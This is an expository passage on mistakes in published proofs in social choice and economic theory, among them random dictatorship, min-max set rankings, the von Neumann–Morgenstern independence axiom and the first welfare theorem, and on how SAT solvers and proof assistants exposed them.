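Brandl and colleagues wanted to show that every fair extension of random dictatorship has a defect of this kind. Their theorem, published in *Economics Letters* in 2016, concerns rules that are anonymous (renaming the voters changes nothing) and neutral (renaming the alternatives just renames the winners). It states that with at least four voters and at least four alternatives, no such rule extends random dictatorship and is both SD-efficient and SD-strategyproof.

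The long part of the proof covers the case of four voters and four alternatives. It assumes that a suitable rule exists and works through 13 profiles, narrowing down the rule's result in each. In the last profile every voter has a single favourite: c for voter 1, b for voter 2, a for voter 3 and b for voter 4. Because the rule extends random dictatorship, it must give b a chance of 1/2, and a and c a chance of 1/4 each. But voter 4, who ranks the alternatives b, c, a, d, can pretend to like b and c equally. This produces the previous profile, where, by the earlier steps, the rule must give b and c a chance of 1/2 each. Lying therefore replaces a 1/4 chance of a with a 1/4 chance of c, which voter 4 prefers, so the rule is not strategyproof, contrary to the assumption.

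A single paragraph then extends the result to larger numbers of voters, a step known as *lifting*. Suppose a suitable rule existed for five voters. Applying it to four voters plus a fifth who is indifferent between all the alternatives would give a rule for four voters. If this four-voter rule kept all the properties of the original, it would contradict the first part of the proof. Brandl and colleagues write that it is easy to verify that the four-voter rule is still anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and SD-strategyproof. They do not mention the remaining property, that the rule extends random dictatorship, although the contradiction in the last profile depends on it.

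The new rule can lack that property. Random dictatorship applies only when every voter has a single favourite, and the added voter never has one, so the assumption does not restrict the five-voter rule in these profiles. For example, a five-voter rule could use random dictatorship when all five voters have a single favourite, and otherwise pick each alternative with equal probability. This rule extends random dictatorship, but the four-voter rule made from it ignores the ballots. The five-voter rule is far from efficient, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. It shows only that the property can be lost when the number of voters is reduced.

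Adding alternatives does not cause this problem, because in the lifting paragraph the extra ones go at the bottom of the four voters' rankings, so anyone with a single favourite still has one. The 2016 proof is therefore sound for exactly four voters and any larger number of alternatives, but it does not establish the result for five or more voters.

Eberl found the error while formalizing the theorem as a warm-up for a harder one. The four-voter case went through quickly. The error was in the lifting paragraph, which Brandl and colleagues had only sketched because such steps are usually uninteresting. In the mailing-list exchange, Eberl estimated that authors answer a polite email about a mistake, even a nontrivial one, about half the time. Brandl and colleagues did answer, and they published a correction.

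### The stronger theorem

The correction adds the assumption that the rule ignores any voter who is indifferent between all the alternatives. Random serial dictatorship satisfies it, because such a voter never narrows down the choice. With this assumption the lifting step works, but the theorem covers fewer rules.

The stronger theorem made the extra assumption unnecessary. It states that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is both SD-efficient and SD-strategyproof, whether or not it extends random dictatorship. Any counterexample to the 2016 theorem would also be a counterexample to this one, so the 2016 theorem is true as published. Because the stronger theorem does not require the rule to extend random dictatorship, its proof does not have to preserve that property in the lifting step.

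Proving it for four voters and four alternatives required a computer search. A voter can rank four alternatives in 75 ways if ties are allowed, so four voters have 75⁴ = 31,640,625 possible profiles, or 471,956 if those that differ only by renaming count as one. For any set of profiles, the four conditions can be written as equations and inequalities about the winning probabilities, joined by "and" and "or". A program called an SMT solver can then determine whether the four conditions can all hold at once. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Christian Geist found a set of 47 profiles for which they can't.

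This left a proof that no person could realistically read, and it relied on an unverified Java program to translate the profiles into conditions. Eberl wrote tools that derive the conditions inside Isabelle, so its kernel checks each one. The tools produced 256 conditions from strategyproofness alone, and Isabelle then took about eight seconds to derive a contradiction.

Eberl also wanted a proof that a person could follow. Eberl guessed a useful fact, such as that some alternative has no chance of winning in a certain profile, and used the solver to check whether a handful of the conditions implied it. If they did, Eberl added the fact to the proof and removed as many conditions as possible from the final step. Repeating this eventually eliminated the final step and left a long chain of small deductions, which used 85 of the 256 conditions and was clear enough to write out as an ordinary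 proof on paper.

This report grades the fault in the 2016 paper as a missing case, because the theorem holds for five or more voters but the paper's proof doesn't show this. The correction treated the fault as a hidden assumption, which would still be the natural grade if the stronger theorem hadn't been proved.

### Ranking sets of outcomes

People sometimes have to choose without knowing any probabilities. Suppose one envelope contains £20 and another contains either £30 or £10, and nobody knows how likely each amount is. Choosing between the envelopes means comparing the set {20} with the set {30, 10}, given only a ranking of the amounts. Economists call this choice under complete uncertainty. Voters also face it when an election may end in a tie and they don't know how the winner will be chosen.

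*Choice under complete uncertainty* (Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert, 2000) proposed four rules for ranking such sets. One of them, the min-max rule, ranks sets by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best outcomes. It therefore ranks {20} above {30, 10}, and {30, 0} above {20, 0}.

They also claimed that the min-max rule is the only ranking of sets that satisfies four axioms. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, list them:

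- *Simple dominance*: if x is better than y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, and {x, y} is better than {y}.
- *Independence*: if set A is better than set B, adding the same new outcome to both does not make B better than A.
- *Simple uncertainty aversion*: a middling outcome for certain is better than a set containing one better and one worse outcome. So {20} is better than {30, 10}.
- *Simple top monotonicity*: replacing the better outcome in a pair with a still better one improves the pair. So {30, 0} is better than {20, 0}.

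A claim of this kind, known as a characterization, has two parts: the rule satisfies the axioms, and no other rule does. Arlegi (2003), in *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"*, showed by counterexample that the first part is false for two of the four rules, min-max and its mirror image max-min, which compares the best outcomes first. Both violate independence, one of the axioms used to characterize them.

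The min-max rule ranks {20} above {30, 10} because 20 is better than 10, the worst outcome in the second set. Adding 0 to both sets makes their worst outcomes equal, so the rule compares the best ones and ranks {30, 10, 0} above {20, 0}. This reverses the ranking, which independence forbids. No example with fewer than four outcomes exists, because with three the rule satisfies all four axioms.

Checking the result against an older theorem would have exposed the mistake without a computer. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that with six or more outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both independence and a stronger form of dominance. Under the stronger form, adding an outcome better than everything in a set always improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it always makes it worse. The min-max rule satisfies this condition because the first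 change raises the best outcome and the second lowers the worst. It therefore violates independence when there are six or more outcomes.

### Searching for contradictions with a SAT solver

Arlegi's counterexample showed that the min-max rule does not satisfy all four axioms, but left open whether some other ranking does. Geist and Endriss settled this as a by-product of a much larger search. Their method combines a check of a small case with a general lifting theorem, and builds on a computer-aided proof of Arrow's theorem by Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin.

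For the small case they used a SAT solver, a program that either finds values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions or determines that no such values exist. Each statement of the form "set A is at least as good as set B" has its own variable, as does each similar statement about two single outcomes. Four outcomes form 15 non-empty sets, so there are 15² + 4² = 241 variables. Each axiom becomes a long list of conditions. Transitivity, for example, adds a condition for every choice of three sets: either A is not at least as good as B, or B is not at least as good as C, or A is at least as good as C.

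The solver confirmed the six-outcome case of Kannai and Peleg's theorem in about five seconds. Checking every ranking directly would be infeasible, because six outcomes form 63 non-empty sets, which have about 10⁹⁷ possible rankings.

Lifting is easier here than for voting rules. If a ranking of the sets built from ten outcomes satisfies independence, then so does the part of it that concerns only four of them, because independence is a claim about *all* sets and outcomes, and removing some cannot make it false. Removing outcomes can falsify an axiom such as "at least three different outcomes exist". Geist and Endriss proved that an axiom still holds after outcomes are removed if it asserts the existence of an outcome only inside a set it has already mentioned. If such axioms contradict each other for some number of outcomes, they do so for every larger number. This result covers a whole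 class of axioms, which can be recognized by how they are written, whereas Tang and Lin had needed a new lifting argument for each theorem.

Geist and Endriss then ran the search on about a million combinations drawn from 20 axioms in the literature, with up to eight outcomes. It took roughly a day and found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, meaning contradictions that disappear if one drops any axiom or reduces the number of outcomes. Somewhat fewer than 84 are distinct new results. A few were already known, and others follow directly from one another because some axioms are weaker versions of others. One is obvious, since it combines uncertainty aversion with its opposite.

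The most striking of the 84 is that the four axioms claimed for the min-max rule contradict each other. Geist and Endriss also give a proof by hand, which needs only four outcomes:

1. By uncertainty aversion, {20} is better than {30, 10}. Adding 0 to both, independence makes {20, 0} at least as good as {30, 10, 0}.
2. By simple dominance, {10, 0} is better than {0}. Adding 30 to both, independence makes {30, 10, 0} at least as good as {30, 0}.
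3. By top monotonicity, {30, 0} is better than {20, 0}. With step 2 and transitivity, {30, 10, 0} is better than {20, 0}, which contradicts step 1.

Therefore, no transitive ranking can satisfy all four axioms, even if it leaves some pairs of sets unranked. The contradiction requires all four axioms, because the solver found a ranking that satisfies each combination of three. The axioms for the max-min rule contradict each other in the same way.

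With four or more outcomes, the other half of the 2000 characterization still holds. Every ranking that satisfies the axioms is the min-max rule, but only because no ranking satisfies them, just as every "supreme" number in the earlier example is even. A proof assistant would have rejected only the first half, which requires proving that the min-max rule satisfies independence.

The characterization is false, because the counterexample uses four ordinary outcomes and nobody meant the theorem only for three or fewer. The repair has to give up independence. Arlegi characterized the two rules differently, keeping as many of the original axioms as possible. For min-max, the new axioms include uncertainty aversion, top monotonicity and monotone consistency, which requires the union of A and B to be at least as good as B whenever A is at least as good as B. Geist and Endriss found that these three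 axioms contradict even a version of independence that applies only when the added outcome is worse than everything in both sets, so there is little room to restore independence.

### A failed proof and a failed claim

Economists could go on citing the theorem on random dictatorship despite the fault in the paper, and they soon had a stronger theorem. But anyone who had used the min-max rule because it was supposedly the only one to satisfy four attractive principles no longer had that justification, and needed to decide whether Arlegi's axioms were as attractive.

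The two errors also require different checks. Running a SAT solver on four outcomes would have exposed the false characterization. A solver could not have found the error in the random dictatorship paper by checking its four-voter case, because that case was correct and the error was in the lifting step, which the solver doesn't check.

In *Erratum to "Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections"*, Peters (2020) reports a gap in another lifting step, in the proof of a theorem about electing committees. Three readers at the University of Amsterdam had pointed it out. The proof turns a rule for m + 1 candidates into a rule for m candidates, but does not show that the new rule never elects the removed candidate. Peters did not know how to close the gap. One solution is to add an axiom that keeps candidates without any approvals off the committee unless there are too few others.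 Eberl's lifting argument avoids the problem by assuming efficiency, since an efficient rule never picks an added alternative that every voter ranks below the original ones.

Researchers can guard against such faults by formalizing both parts of the proof. Brandt, Eberl and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency* for a voting theorem whose original proof relied on an unverified translation for a SAT solver. They used Isabelle to check both the case of three voters and three alternatives and the step from there to larger numbers.

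## Expected utility: the axiom von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state

The voting rules in the last section had to compare lotteries without knowing anyone's utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which a person's choices among lotteries reveal their utilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It is still the standard justification for modelling people as maximizers of expected utility and also comes up in arguments about whether capable AI systems would maximize utility.

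Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book did not list one of the expected utility theorem's main conditions among its axioms. Economists worked this out by hand within a few years, long before anyone formalized the theorem.

### The theorem

Take a finite, non-empty set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. If p and r are lotteries and α is a number from 0 to 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r plays p with probability α and r otherwise. Suppose a person's ranking of the lotteries is complete and transitive, like the preference relations defined earlier, and meets two more conditions:

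- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- *Independence*: for any r and any α greater than 0 and at most 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

Then there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function v that works equals au + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

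To see why independence is appealing, suppose Ann will stay at home if a coin lands tails and go to either a concert or a film if it lands heads. She has to choose between the concert and the film before the toss. Her choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so if she prefers the concert to the film, she should choose the concert.

### The proof

1. There are finitely many outcomes, so there is a best one, B, and a worst one, W. No lottery is better than B, because repeated mixing of certain outcomes produces every lottery, and by independence a mixture of two lotteries no better than B is itself no better than B. Similarly, no lottery is worse than W. If B and W are equally good, the person is indifferent between all lotteries and any constant utility function works. The remaining steps assume that B is strictly better than W.
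2. A higher chance of B is better. Let t be the lottery that gives B with probability α and W otherwise. By independence, t is strictly better than W, because it comes from mixing B with W, while mixing W with itself just gives W. A lottery with a smaller chance β of B is a mixture of t and W, in which t has probability β/α. Independence then makes it strictly worse than t.
3. By continuity, every lottery p is exactly as good as some mixture of B and W, and by step 2 there is only one such mixture. Let U(p) be the probability of B in it. Then p is at least as good as q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q).
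4. In a mixture αp + (1 − α)q, independence allows us to replace p by its equivalent mixture of B and W, and then to do the same for q. The result gives B with probability αU(p) + (1 − α)U(q), so this is the value of U for the whole mixture.
5. Let u(x) be the value of U for getting outcome x for certain. Building a lottery p out of certain outcomes and applying step 4 each time shows that U(p) is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes, which is the expected utility of p.
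6. Suppose the expected values of another function v also represent the ranking. Outcome x is exactly as good as getting B with probability u(x) and W otherwise, so v(x) = u(x)v(B) + (1 − u(x))v(W). This equals au(x) + b with a = v(B) − v(W) and b = v(W), and a is positive because B is better than W.

Suppose Ann thinks a concert is best and staying at home is worst, and she finds a film exactly as good as a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of home. Her utilities are 1 for the concert, 0.6 for the film and 0 for home. A lottery with a 30% chance of the concert, 50% of the film and 20% of home has expected utility 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so she should find it exactly as good as the film.

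### Where the 1944 text assumed independence

In the 1944 book, a "utility" corresponds to an indifference class and is not yet a number, as Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). The indifference class of a lottery p, written [p], contains all lotteries exactly as good as p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reasoned that because people can combine lotteries with probabilities, they must also be able to combine the utilities attached to those lotteries in this way. Their axioms are about mixtures of utilities, which amount to mixtures of classes.

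The natural way to mix [p] with [r] is to take the class of αp + (1 − α)r. This is well defined only if αp + (1 − α)r and αp′ + (1 − α)r are equally good whenever p and p′ are. That condition is a form of independence, and the book assumed it by treating mixtures of utilities as meaningful.

Some operations do not transfer to classes in this way. Suppose we combine two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators. Combining 1/2 with 1/3 gives 2/5, but combining 2/4 with 1/3 gives 3/7. Since 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, this is an operation on written fractions, not on numbers.

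Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to physical quantities such as mass. Swapping one object on a scale for another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that this is well established for objects, whereas research on risk has found that people's preferences often violate the corresponding condition.

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known violations of independence in Paris in 1952. In one version, people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. The options in the second choice are those in the first, each mixed with a 99% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both.

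These preferences also show why a mixture of classes can be undefined. Suppose someone who has them is indifferent between $100 million for certain and a 99% chance of $500 million, so that the two lotteries belong to the same class. A 1% chance of the first is a 1% chance of $100 million, and a 1% chance of the second is a 0.99% chance of $500 million. This person strictly prefers the latter, so a 1% chance of the class has no definite value.

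### Who noticed, and what the omission cost

According to Fishburn and Wakker, the omission caused great confusion. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage claimed that it was enough to assume a weaker condition, that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson convinced Savage that this condition was not enough.

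Suppose, for example, that Ben gives the concert, the film and home scores of 1, ½ and 0, and scores a lottery by the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by probability but with the film's probability counted three times. The score of a mixture is still a weighted average of the scores of its two parts, so it lies between them, as the weaker condition requires. The film and a coin toss between the concert and home both score ½, so Ben is indifferent between them. If each is mixed equally with the concert, the coin toss becomes a ¾ chance of the concert and a ¼ chance of home, which scores ¾. The film becomes an even chance of the concert or the film, which scores (1 + 3 × ½)/(1 + 3) = ⅝. Ben now prefers the mixture with the coin toss, which violates independence.

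Norman Dalkey may have been the first to see how the book had used independence, but few people noticed his 1949 paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published independence as an explicit condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, but neither identified exactly why the book had managed without it. Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. In the preface to their 1953 edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that their discussion of "natural operations" covered the substance of the new axiom, but they did not add it to their axioms.

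Accounts differ on how much credit Samuelson deserves. The HET Website's *The Early Debates* says that Marschak proposed the axiom in 1950 and that Samuelson did so independently in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker, who drew on letters and interviews, report that Samuelson credited Marschak with pointing it out in 1950.

Fishburn and Wakker stress that the book's analysis is mathematically correct. The theorem follows if utilities are objects that can be mixed. An assumption is hidden only in the version that economists apply, which is about a person's preferences between lotteries. That assumption, independence, takes one line to state, but it matters a good deal because it is the condition that critics of expected utility most often reject, and readers of the 1944 axioms could not see that they were accepting it.

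Whether a proof assistant would have caught the omission depends on how the user set up the problem. If the user defined utilities as classes of lotteries, they would have to prove in Lean that mixing two classes gives the same result whichever members represent them. This does not follow from the other axioms, so the user would get stuck and discover that one was missing. If the user instead introduced utilities as a new type with a mixing operation, as the book did, Lean would accept the theorem without that proof.

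### What the formalizations had to spell out

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) published an Isabelle proof of the theorem in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. The proof has almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas, according to their accompanying paper, *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*. Earlier that year, they had formalized parts of market theory in *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem*. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean 4 proof that also covers uniqueness.

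Neither project found a mistake in the theorem. Economists already knew which mixing weights to allow, how the forms of independence relate, and that the theorem extends to infinite sets of outcomes. The Isabelle project's main addition was a record of which assumptions each step uses. Most of the literature assumes all the axioms from the start, whereas Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, adds them one at a time. Step 2 of the proof above needs only completeness, transitivity and independence. Parsert first assumes finitely many outcomes when finding the best and worst ones, and continuity when calibrating lotteries against them.

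The proof needs finiteness because an infinite set may have no best outcome. If the prizes are £1, £2, £3 and so on, there is always a better one. Parsert and Kaliszyk note, citing a textbook by David Kreps, that the theorem also holds for infinite sets, but they did not formalize that version. The finiteness assumption is unnecessary for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, because we can pick any two prizes that are not equally good and measure all the others against them. Lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes need further conditions, because their expected utility can be infinite. For example, if prizes with utilities 2, 4, 8, ... have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, ..., each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

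One lemma in the Isabelle file carries a comment that it is "never mentioned in literature anywhere". It states that if p and q are equally good, then αr + (1 − α)p and αr + (1 − α)q are equally good too. The independence axiom puts the common lottery r second, while the lemma puts it first. On paper, one can simply reorder the sum, but a mixture in Isabelle is a function with its inputs in a fixed order, so Parsert had to prove that swapping the two lotteries and replacing α by 1 − α gives the same mixture. The case α = 1 also needs separate treatment, because it gives p and q weight 0, which the axiom excludes. The lemma adds nothing to the economics, even if it is new in print.

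### Why the mixing weight cannot be zero

Independence is an equivalence here: p is at least as good as q *exactly when* the first mixture is at least as good as the second. This fails at weight 0. Let p be staying at home, q the concert and r the film, and use Ann's utilities of 0, 1 and 0.6:

| Weight α on home or the concert | Home mixed with the film | Concert mixed with the film | Is the first mixture at least as good? |
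|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.604 | No |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

Ann does not find home at least as good as the concert, so the answer should be "no" in every row. At weight 0, both mixtures are the film, and the film is at least as good as itself. An axiom that included weight 0 would therefore require Ann to find home at least as good as the concert. The same argument works for any two lotteries in either order, so only someone indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy this axiom, which differs from the right one by a single character in a formal definition.

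Only one direction of the equivalence fails at weight 0. If p is at least as good as q, the mixtures are still in the right order because they are identical, and Parsert proves this as a separate lemma. Weight 1 is harmless because the mixtures are then p and q themselves. The Isabelle definition includes weight 1, but by another lemma, leaving it out makes no difference. Fishburn and Wakker had already used only weights strictly between 0 and 1.

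### Three one-way versions of independence

Many authors state independence as a one-way condition instead. Fishburn and Wakker list three versions:

- If p and q are equally good, the mixtures are equally good.
- If p is at least as good as q, the first mixture is at least as good as the second.
- If p is strictly better than q, the first mixture is strictly better than the second.

The three versions are equivalent under suitable ordering and continuity conditions. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed that the first version is enough even if it covers only equal mixtures (α = ½). Today's most popular version of the theorem, published by Niels Erik Jensen in 1967, uses the third.

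Without continuity, a person's preferences can satisfy the first two versions but violate the third. Suppose Cleo judges every lottery by its best possible outcome, however unlikely. If the best outcome of p is at least as good as that of q, this remains true after mixing both with r, so she satisfies the first two versions. She violates the third because she prefers the concert to the film, but is indifferent when each is mixed equally with the concert, since both mixtures could produce the concert. She also violates continuity. Any chance of the concert, however small, is as good to her as the concert itself, so no mixture of the concert and home is exactly as good as the film.

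Li assumes the first and third versions and proves in Lean that together they imply the two-way condition. The proof considers three cases: p is better, q is better, or they are equally good. Completeness guarantees that one of these holds.

### A continuity axiom that is too strong

The Isabelle proof uses the continuity condition stated above, in which some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. In another common version, if p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse, with both weights strictly between 0 and 1.

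Li's paper prints a variant of the second version. It still requires p to be strictly better than r, but p only has to be at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r. This makes the axiom too strong, because q can be the same lottery as p. Let p and q both be the concert, and let r be staying at home. If Ann prefers the concert to home, the axiom requires some mixture of the two to be strictly better than the concert. But Li proves in the same paper that independence makes the concert strictly better than every such mixture.

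Therefore, no one with even one strict preference can satisfy the printed axioms. The existence theorem is true, but it covers only people who are indifferent between all lotteries, for whom any constant utility function works. This is a translation error, because the theorem Li set out to formalize is correct. Li evidently had the usual condition in mind, since the paper's worked example has p strictly better than q and q strictly better than r. Making both preferences in the axiom strict would repair the proof, if the cases where q is exactly as good as p or r are handled separately, with weights of 1 and 0 respectively.

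Lean could not detect this fault, because a proof from axioms that are too strong is still valid. A reader can find it by hand with the case p = q. Following Paulson's advice to prove basic facts about a new definition would also have exposed it. Li reports checking that expected-utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence, and an attempt to prove continuity would have failed. The paper's sample agent, which is supposed to choose between stocks, has placeholder code that rates every lottery at least as good as every other. It therefore has no strict preferences and does satisfy the axioms, so it would not have revealed the fault.

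### Debreu's continuous utility function

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu made a mistake about another kind of continuity, in a theorem that does not involve lotteries. Suppose a person ranks bundles of goods, and small enough changes to two bundles never overturn a strict preference between them. Debreu's theorem is that such a person has a *continuous* utility function, one that never jumps when the bundle changes gradually. Economists rely on it when they use calculus or look for the best affordable bundle.

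A utility function that does jump is easier to construct. Suppose the only good is wine, in any amount up to one litre, and more is better. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and give the first a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. Let the utility of an amount be the total weight of the fractions that do not exceed it. Larger amounts have higher utility, because there is always a fraction between two different amounts, but the utility jumps at every fraction.

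If the utility had only a few jumps, one could close each by lowering all the utilities above it. But this utility rises only by jumping, so closing every jump would give all amounts the same utility.

The general proof must remove infinitely many unwanted jumps while keeping the utilities in order, and Debreu's 1954 argument for this step was faulty. He published a correct one in 1964, based on a result now known as the open gap lemma. By this lemma, one can always reassign the utility numbers, without changing their order, so that every interval still missing between them has the utility of an actual alternative at each end. In the wine example, the amount in litres can serve as the utility, and no interval is missing. If shops sold only amounts up to one litre or from two to three litres, the numbers between 1 and 2 would be missing, which is harmless because the available amounts jump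 there too.

The 1954 fault is a gap in the proof on the scale used here, because the step was true and the theorem held as stated. This gap was much larger than those in the short proofs of Arrow's theorem, because filling it required a new lemma.

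## The first welfare theorem: assumptions that could be dropped

Economists often describe the first welfare theorem as the mathematical version of Adam Smith's invisible hand. If everyone in a market takes prices as given and buys the best goods they can afford, no other way of dividing the goods would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The proof takes about half a page. But some authors state the theorem for models with conditions the proof never uses, and the 2018 Isabelle formalization left out many of these.

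### What the theorem states

In a pure exchange economy, people trade goods but don't produce them. Each person starts with a bundle of goods, their endowment, and ranks all the bundles in their consumption set, meaning the bundles they could possibly consume. They can afford any bundle that costs no more than their endowment at the given prices. An allocation gives each person a bundle, and it is feasible if it uses no more of any good than exists.

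- *Competitive equilibrium*: a list of prices and a feasible allocation in which each person has the best bundle they can afford.
- *Pareto efficiency*: an allocation is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- *Local non-satiation*: however close you stay to a bundle, some other bundle in the consumption set is strictly better for the person.

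The theorem is that if everyone's preferences are locally non-satiated, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Efficiency is a modest standard. Hammond (1997) points out in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* that an economy can be efficient even if a dictator consumes everything except what slaves need to stay alive.

Local non-satiation is also a weak assumption. Someone who dislikes noise can satisfy it by always wanting a little more bread, so it doesn't require people to want more of every good.

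### The proof, and where it uses each assumption

1. Any bundle that a person strictly prefers to their equilibrium bundle costs more than their endowment is worth. Otherwise they would have bought it.
2. Any bundle y that is at least as good as their equilibrium bundle costs at least as much as their endowment is worth. If y cost less, they could also afford every bundle close enough to y. By local non-satiation, one of these would be strictly better than y, and by transitivity it would be strictly better than the equilibrium bundle, which contradicts step 1.
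3. The equilibrium bundle is as good as itself, so by step 2 the person spends everything they have. Adding this up over everyone gives Walras's law: the total cost of what people buy equals the total value of what they own.
4. Suppose another allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. By steps 1 and 2, it costs more in total than all the endowments are worth.
5. A feasible allocation uses no more of any good than exists, so if no price is negative, it cannot cost more than the endowments. The other allocation is therefore not feasible.

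Including firms adds little to the argument. In equilibrium, each firm already chooses its most profitable plan, so no other production plan could cover the extra cost in step 4.

Walras's law requires only that demand and supply have the same total value. Kaliszyk and Parsert describe it as the mathematical form of "supply equals demand", which is a stronger condition. Suppose Ann owns 10 apples and Ben owns 10 loaves, and each has utility equal to apples times loaves, so each spends half their money on each good. If apples cost £1 and loaves £2, they want 15 apples and 7½ loaves between them. Demand and supply are both worth £30, as the law requires, but there are too few apples and too many loaves.

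Step 4 compares two totals, which is safe when there are finitely many people. Suppose instead that people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Person n owns one loaf baked on day n, can eat on days n and n + 1, and cares only about the total eaten. If every loaf costs £1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to keep their own loaf. Now let person 1 give half a loaf to person 0, person 2 give three quarters to person 1, person 3 give seven eighths to person 2, and so on. Everyone is better off because they receive more than they give. Both allocations have infinite total value, so comparing them produces no contradiction. Hammond notes that such failures can arise with infinitely many people and goods, as in models where generations overlap forever.

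### Non-satiation is needed, and convexity is not

Suppose again that Ann owns 10 apples and Ben owns 10 loaves, with every item priced at £1. Ben's utility is still apples times loaves. Ann now has a use for at most 4 apples and 4 loaves, so her utility is the number of apples she has, up to 4, plus the number of loaves, up to 4.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ann's utility | Ben's bundle | Ben's utility |
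|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5 apples, 5 loaves | 8 | 5 apples, 5 loaves | 25 |
| Alternative | 4 apples, 4 loaves | 8 | 6 apples, 6 loaves | 36 |

The first row is an equilibrium because Ben has the best bundle that £10 can buy, and Ann prefers no other bundle to the one she has. It is inefficient because Ann could give Ben an apple and a loaf without being worse off. The proof fails at step 2 because four of each is as good for Ann as five of each but costs £8 instead of £10.

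The inefficiency arises even though this economy meets the other usual conditions. Both people have complete, transitive, continuous and convex preferences, where convex means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Neither person consumes a negative amount.

Hammond proves that even without non-satiation, a competitive equilibrium is weakly efficient, meaning that no feasible allocation makes *everyone* better off. Step 1 is enough to prove this, because an allocation that made everyone better off would give each person a strictly better bundle. The equilibrium in the example is weakly efficient because nobody can make Ann better off.

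The theorem does not need preferences to be convex. Suppose Ann has 10 apples and Ben has 10 loaves, and each cares only about whichever good they have more of, so their utility is the larger of their two quantities. Either 10 apples or 10 loaves gives a utility of 10, but an even mixture, 5 of each, gives only 5, so these preferences are not convex. If every item costs £1, Ann keeping her apples and Ben keeping his loaves is an equilibrium. It is also efficient, because both have a utility of 10 and nobody can get more when there are only 10 of each good.

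### What the formalization compared and removed

Kaliszyk and Parsert's formalization has 1,818 lines of proof. They first had to reconcile textbooks that define the same terms differently. Under local non-satiation, for every positive ε, there must be a better bundle *at most* ε away in the textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, but *less than* ε away in Jehle and Reny's. The two definitions are equivalent, because a bundle at most ε/2 away is also less than ε away. Kaliszyk and Parsert also proved that two definitions of convex preferences are equivalent.

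Ross Starr's textbook assumes monotonicity, the condition that a larger bundle is always better. This implies local non-satiation if every bundle larger than a possible one is also possible, but someone who dislikes a good can be locally non-satiated without having monotonic preferences. A theorem that assumes monotonicity therefore covers fewer people. Border (2019), in *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, calls the stronger assumption "in a way harmless". Under a mild continuity condition, one can replace a person's utility for a bundle with the highest utility they could get by throwing part of it away. The new utility function is monotonic, and it leads to the same purchases as long as all prices are positive.

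Kaliszyk and Parsert then proved the theorem in two models, one of pure exchange and one that adds firms, which people own through shares. The second follows an article by Geanakoplos on the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard model of a whole market economy. While formalizing it, they noticed that the proof did not use many of the model's conditions, including convexity of the consumption and production sets. They dropped these conditions and called the result the "Pre-Arrow-Debreu" model.

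| Condition | In their main theorems? | Does the theorem need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex consumption and production sets | No | No |
| Local non-satiation | Yes | Yes, for full efficiency |
| Finitely many people | Yes | Yes, if there are infinitely many goods |
| No negative prices | Yes | Only if people can discard goods for free |
| A utility function for each person | Yes | No |

The paper describes its assumptions as more precise than those in the economics literature. That is fair for the Arrow–Debreu model, but economists already knew that the conditions were unnecessary. Hammond's 1997 chapter proves the theorem by hand from local non-satiation alone and assumes convexity only for other results. Isabelle made the unnecessary conditions hard to miss, because its users can add an assumption only when a step fails without it.

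### Conditions that the formal version adds

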